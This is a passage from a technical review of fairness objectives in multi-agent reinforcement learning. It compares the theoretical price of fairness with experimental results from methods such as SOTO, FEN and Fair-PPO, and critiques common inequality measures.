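They assume that a central decision-maker chooses the allocation, that the achievable returns form a convex set, and that every agent has the same maximum achievable return. Under the same assumptions, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) finds the exact worst case for Nash welfare, which is slightly lower unless n is a square number.

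| Agents | Nash welfare, 2011 limit | Nash welfare, exact worst case | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 50 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 92.3% |

Suppose five agents share an hour of machine time, and each has a job worth 1. Two agents need half an hour to finish, the other three need the full hour, and a partly finished job earns a proportional share of its reward. The highest total is 2, from serving the two fast agents. Nash welfare gives everyone 12 minutes, so the returns are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 1.4, which is 30% less. Maximin does worst when three agents need 20 minutes and two need the full hour. The highest total is then 3, but maximin gives each agent a reward of ⅓, for a total of 1.67.

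The 2011 limit for Nash welfare follows from the property, described earlier, that the percentage gains and losses from leaving the Nash optimum add up to zero or less. Let each agent's highest possible return be 1, and suppose the highest total comes from giving m agents 1 each and the others nothing. The property then implies that, at the Nash optimum, these m agents' returns add up to at least m²/n. Each of the other n − m agents gets at least 1/n, so the Nash total is at least (m² + n − m)/n. The ratio of this bound to the highest total, m, is smallest when m = √n, which gives the formula.

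The loss can be larger when the agents' highest returns differ. If one agent can earn 100 from the hour and the other four can earn 1 each, Nash welfare still divides the time equally. The total is then 20.8 instead of 100, a loss of 79%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the percentage loss is greatest in cases like this one, where one agent's highest return is large and everyone else's is very small. Maximin would give each agent about 0.25 and lose almost 99% of the total. To avoid this, both papers apply maximin to each agent's return as a share of its own maximum, which here divides the time equally, as Nash welfare does.

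These percentages are meaningful only if the returns are in the same unit. If the 100 is just a number of points the designer chose, dividing the first agent's rewards by 100 leaves the Nash division unchanged but reduces the loss in total reward to zero, because every division of the hour then gives a total reward of 1.

The limits also depend on convexity. They apply to ex ante objectives when policies can randomize, but the loss under an ex post objective can exceed them. Suppose the available returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0.1). Maximizing ex ante Nash welfare gives a coin flip between the first two, which loses no total reward. Maximizing ex post Nash welfare gives (0.1, 0.1), which loses 98%, far more than the limit for two agents.

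When the agents are interchangeable, an ex ante fair objective should not reduce the total reward. The designer can take the policy with the highest total and assign its roles at random before each episode. This keeps the total the same and gives all agents equal expected returns, so every symmetric objective that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton and Pareto principles ranks this arrangement first. Many experiments use interchangeable agents. If a fair objective lowers the total in one of them, either the agents have not learned the best policy or the objective requires equality within each episode.

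### Early methods

FEN (Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu, 2019) gives each agent a controller that switches between several policies. One pursues the agent's own reward, and the others are meant to make the outcome fairer. The agents estimate the group's average return by passing messages. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) objected that FEN defines fairness by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean), which, like Jain's index, doesn't account for efficiency.

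Their own method, SOTO, trains agents on a group objective such as the generalized Gini or an α-fair sum. Each agent has two policies:

1. A self-oriented policy learns to maximize the agent's own return and recommends probabilities for the possible actions.
2. A team-oriented policy receives this recommendation and learns to raise the group objective.

To train the second policy, the agents share estimates of how much better or worse their actions turned out than expected, and the algorithm combines them using the moving weights described earlier. The estimates are rough because each agent ignores the others' effect on its own return.

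Zimmer and colleagues tested SOTO in several small tasks, including a traffic simulation and Job Scheduling, where agents compete for a single server. In another task, the Matthew Effect, ten agents similar to Pac-Man chase three ghosts, and each catch makes an agent larger and faster, which makes the next catch easier. SOTO did much better than earlier methods on both total reward and equality. Later researchers have used it as a baseline, with very uneven results.

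### Totals in recent experiments

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran Job Scheduling with four agents on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 times for each method. They also tested their own penalty for returns that fall outside a band around the group's mean.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, which adds a penalty to PPO for differences between two groups, such as people with and without a mobility impairment. The penalty combines the gap between the groups' average past returns with the gap between their average predicted returns, and the designer chooses a weight for each. In the HospitalSim task, three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. About 300 patients arrive each day, and the penalty compares the patients' rewards, not the agents'.

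The table gives exact results from both studies. The coefficient of variation (CV) for four agents is 0 if all returns are equal and 1.73 if one agent receives the entire return. The gap is the difference between the average rewards of patients with and without an impairment.

| Task and total | Method | Total | Change from baseline | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Scheduling, server use | Independent PPO (baseline) | 0.99 | – | CV 1.56 |
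| Job Scheduling, server use | SOTO with a Gini objective | 0.99 | 0% | CV 1.71 |
| Job Scheduling, server use | FEN | 0.93 | −6% | CV 1.04 |
| Job Scheduling, server use | FEN with the band penalty | 0.94 | −5% | CV 0.81 |
| Job Scheduling, server use | WQMIX, a variant of QMIX | 0.35 | −65% | CV 0.22 |
| Job Scheduling, server use | WQMIX with the band penalty | 0.78 | −21% | CV 0.98 |
| HospitalSim, patients treated per day | PPO (baseline) | 105.9 | – | Gap 6.83 |
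| HospitalSim, patients treated per day | Fair-PPO, weights 0.25 (past) and 0.5 (predicted) | 105.8 | 0% | Gap 6.62 |
| HospitalSim, patients treated per day | Fair-PPO, weights 0.5 (past) and 0.25 (predicted) | 68.7 | −35% | Gap 5.31 |
| HospitalSim, patients treated per day | SOTO with an α-fair objective | 240.0 | +127% | Gap 9.10 |

The losses of 5% and 6% in Job Scheduling are well below the theoretical limit of 25% for Nash welfare with four agents, but they are little evidence of how much total reward must be given up for fairness. The agents are interchangeable and could take turns, so each could have the server almost a quarter of the time. No method came close to that equal split, and with FEN and the band penalty, the agent that used the server least had it only 5% of the time.

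SOTO's result is a failure of training, because the agents ended up far from the best policy under their own objective. One agent used the server 98% of the time, and the others hardly used it. With Gini weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this outcome scores about 0.10, while four equal shares of the same total would score about 0.25.

In HospitalSim, the 35% loss is hard to trust because the baseline is unstable. La Malfa and colleagues report that ordinary PPO treated 105.9 patients a day in one comparison and 63.9 in another. That difference is larger than the loss that appears to come from the penalty.

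Fairness lowered total reward more clearly in Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which one group of agents prefers red berries and another prefers blue. Half the agents in each group can move only every second turn, so the agents are not interchangeable and fairness can require giving up some total reward. Fair-PPO's total reward fell further below PPO's as the gap between slow and fast agents narrowed. In the fairest runs, the agents spent more time ripening bushes, which benefits others, and less time eating.

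Surprisingly, slow agents lost about as much reward as fast ones, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025). This is close to levelling down, since the gap narrowed while both groups became worse off. The loss that La Malfa and colleagues measured therefore comes from penalizing a gap, and an objective that gives priority to the slow agents would not justify making them worse off.

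### A team trained on an ex post objective

*Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that ex post fairness can reduce total reward. The first of two actions leads to returns of (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and the second to (8, 0) or (1, 7), also with equal probability. The expected product is 11 for the first action and 3.5 for the second, so ex post Nash welfare selects the first. But the expected returns are (4, 3) for the first action and (4.5, 3.5) for the second, so choosing the first lowers both expected returns and reduces their total by 12.5%.

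They then trained delivery teams to maximize ex post Nash welfare, the product of the numbers of households served of each type. Teams of two agents served two types of household, and teams of three served three types. Each agent carried enough for four households and chose its actions based on its own observations and the deliveries made so far.

For each type, the researchers divided the share the team served by the share a planner would serve if it divided the deliveries as proportionally as possible. The team's score for an episode was the lowest of these ratios. The decentralized team's median score was around 90%, about the same as for a central controller and for a team in which each agent served only one type. With two agents, the decentralized team finished in under 300 steps, compared with about 350 for the central controller and 400 for the specialized agents.

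None of these teams maximized the total, so the experiment doesn't measure how much total reward fairness gives up. Any loss would be small in this design, because every delivery counts the same and a team that uses all its supplies gets the same total however it divides them. In one of the researchers' examples, three agents can make 12 deliveries to 7 houses, 4 tower buildings and 3 villas. Serving 6, 3 and 3 gets a perfect score and serving 5, 4 and 3 gets 83%, though both make 12 deliveries.

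Nash welfare ranks these two results in the opposite order, since the products are 54 and 60. A team that perfectly maximized its training objective would therefore lose points on the researchers' fairness score, and this mismatch may partly explain a median of 90%.

### When a fair objective appears to raise the total

No policy can earn more than the maximum total reward, so if agents trained on a fair objective earn more than a baseline, the baseline either failed to reach that maximum or was trained to maximize something other than total reward.

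Selfish agents in a social dilemma each maximize their own reward rather than the group's total, so comparing a fair objective with selfish learning doesn't show how it compares with the sum. For example, inequity-averse agents earned more than selfish ones in Cleanup, though they earned far less in Harvest because of fines. Agents that share the group total as their reward might achieve the same gain in Cleanup.

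A fair objective might also raise total reward, because its extra weight on low returns could keep a lazy agent learning after its teammates have found useful policies.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) report results that fit this explanation. Their algorithm, FAPPO, adds Gini weights to independent PPO. They tested it with three agents on a 5-by-2 grid with random movement and with ten agents in the Matthew Effect environment. FAPPO and a version that lets agents communicate achieved a higher total reward and a lower coefficient of variation than independent PPO, VDN, QMIX, FEN and SOTO. On the grid, FAPPO also clearly raised the lowest reward any agent received.

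However, FAPPO uses the team's reward instead of each agent's own when it estimates how good an action was. Each update therefore pushes an agent towards a higher team total, and a positive Gini weight changes only the size of the push. If lagging agents get larger updates, they may catch up sooner, which would be useful in training, but the agents would still be learning to maximize the sum.

Other gains come from weak baselines. In Job Scheduling, WQMIX kept the server busy only 35% of the time, while independent PPO reached 99%. Adding the band penalty, a fairness penalty, raised WQMIX's figure to 78%, more than doubling the total, but it also raised the coefficient of variation from 0.22 to 0.98. The penalty probably moved the agents out of a poor policy in which they split a small total almost equally.

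The same caution applies to SOTO's 240 patients in HospitalSim. Ordinary PPO sent only 6% of patients to the right ward and 56% to a wrong one, while SOTO sent 28% to the right ward. SOTO's advantage over such a weak baseline could come from its two-policy design as easily as from its objective. Separating the two effects would require training SOTO on the plain sum.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to such a test, though with one agent that has several goals. The three tasks are balancing two endangered species, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. The baseline, Envelope, learns policies for many different weighted sums. Three new versions use a Gini objective instead and scored highest on it in all three tasks. The version that can also choose actions at random collected the most resources in the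 gathering task, though less evenly than the other fair versions.

These totals do not measure how much total reward fair objectives give up, because they are averages over all the policies an algorithm learned. Envelope's average includes policies for unequal weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1, and those policies are not meant to maximize the unweighted sum.

Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the learned policies match or beat. It gives a better idea of where the improvement came from. These are the results for the gathering task.

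| Version | Hypervolume (hundred thousands) |
|---|---|
| Envelope, weighted sums | 17.5 |
| Gini objective | 16.9 |
| Gini objective, with running totals in the state | 20.4 |
| Gini objective, with running totals and random choices | 24.4 |

Changing the objective alone made no clear difference. The improvement appeared when the agent could remember past rewards and randomize, and Envelope could do neither. Random choices can raise the hypervolume by filling gaps between policies, without raising the highest sum, so this improvement does not show that fairness increases the total.

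### The same agent always comes last

Suppose nine of ten agents get 10 in every episode and the tenth gets 5. The Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two agents divided by twice the mean, is only 0.05, where 0 means perfect equality. Jain's index is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Both stay the same whether a different agent gets 5 each time or the same one always does.

Nguyen and colleagues criticize the Gini coefficient, Jain's index and the coefficient of variation for showing how unequal the returns are but not which agents do badly. An index of average returns can hide inequality within episodes, as in Coin flip, while an index computed separately for each episode can hide the fact that the same agent is always behind.

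Their alternative allows each return to differ from the mean by a chosen fraction τ, such as 10%. For each agent, they calculate how far the return lies outside this band:

eᵢ = max(|Rᵢ − mean| − τ × mean, 0).

The measure is half the sum of the differences between each eᵢ and the average e, divided by the number of agents. During training, the algorithm raises the penalty's weight when the measure is above a chosen limit and lowers it when the measure is below. In Job Scheduling, adding this penalty reduced the measure by 41% for COMA, a method with a central critic, and by 32% for FEN. The smallest share of server time any agent received rose only from 0 to 0.03 for COMA and from 0.03 to 0.05 for FEN, changes no larger than the typical variation between runs.

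The researchers describe the goal as keeping every agent inside the band, but their measure is zero whenever all agents are equally far outside it. For returns of (10, 10, 0, 0), every agent is 5 away from the mean of 5, so the measure is zero even though half the agents have nothing. With two agents, the measure is always zero. Moving 5 units from the first agent to the third makes the returns more equal, at (5, 10, 5, 0), but raises the measure from 0 to about 1.1 with τ = 10%. This contradicts the researchers' claim that such transfers reduce the measure.

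Swapping two agents' returns doesn't change the measure either, so its average over many episodes is the same whether one agent always loses or a different agent loses each time. The training method also penalizes each agent outside the band separately, and this penalty does depend on which agent it is. But the penalty's weight shrinks when the overall measure is low, even if it is low because every agent is equally far from the mean.

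A simpler remedy is to report each agent's average return over many episodes alongside an inequality index for single episodes. In the example with ten agents, the averages would show whether one agent always gets 5. The report should also include the total reward. In Job Scheduling, agents that acted at random had a coefficient of variation of 0.26, much lower than FEN's, but they left the server idle 84% of the time.

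### From small simulations to larger systems

The largest learning team in these studies had ten agents. The theoretical worst-case loss is much larger for bigger groups, but it requires extreme differences between agents. With 50 agents, Nash welfare gives up 74% of total reward only if seven agents each need a seventh of the hour and the other 43 need all of it.

When agents differ less, the share of total reward that a fair objective gives up can stay the same as the group grows. Suppose half the agents earn 2 per hour of machine time and half earn 1, with no limit on how much one agent can use. The highest possible total is 2 per hour, while maximizing Nash welfare divides the time equally and earns 1.5. The loss is 25% for two agents and also for 2,000. For a designer, how differently agents use a resource is therefore a better guide to the likely loss than the size of the group.

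Studies of organ allocation, where the differences are real, offer some further evidence. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* reports that Hasankhani and Khademi found that Nash welfare loses less total benefit than maximin in a model of the US heart transplant system, and that Dickerson and colleagues found that fair allocations lose little total benefit in the standard model of kidney exchange. These results come from mathematical models and simulations with a central planner, so they don't show that separate learning agents would find the fair allocation.

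Learning gets harder as teams grow, because each agent's effect on the total is harder to detect and ex post objectives need running totals for more agents. Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a lot of experience to learn and that they tested it only on small problems. But with three agents, a version in which each agent tracked only its own deliveries matched the fairness score of the version that tracked the whole team's, and it finished in about 180 steps instead of 380. This works only if the designer can split the team's reward into a part for each agent.

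Weak baselines are also harder to detect in a large system. In Job Scheduling, a server in use 35% of the time is clearly doing badly, because the maximum is 100%. Nobody knows the highest possible total for a city's traffic lights. If training on a fair objective gives a higher total there than training on the sum, engineers can continue training the fair policy on the sum. If the total then rises, the increase is a lower bound on how much total reward the fair policy gave up.
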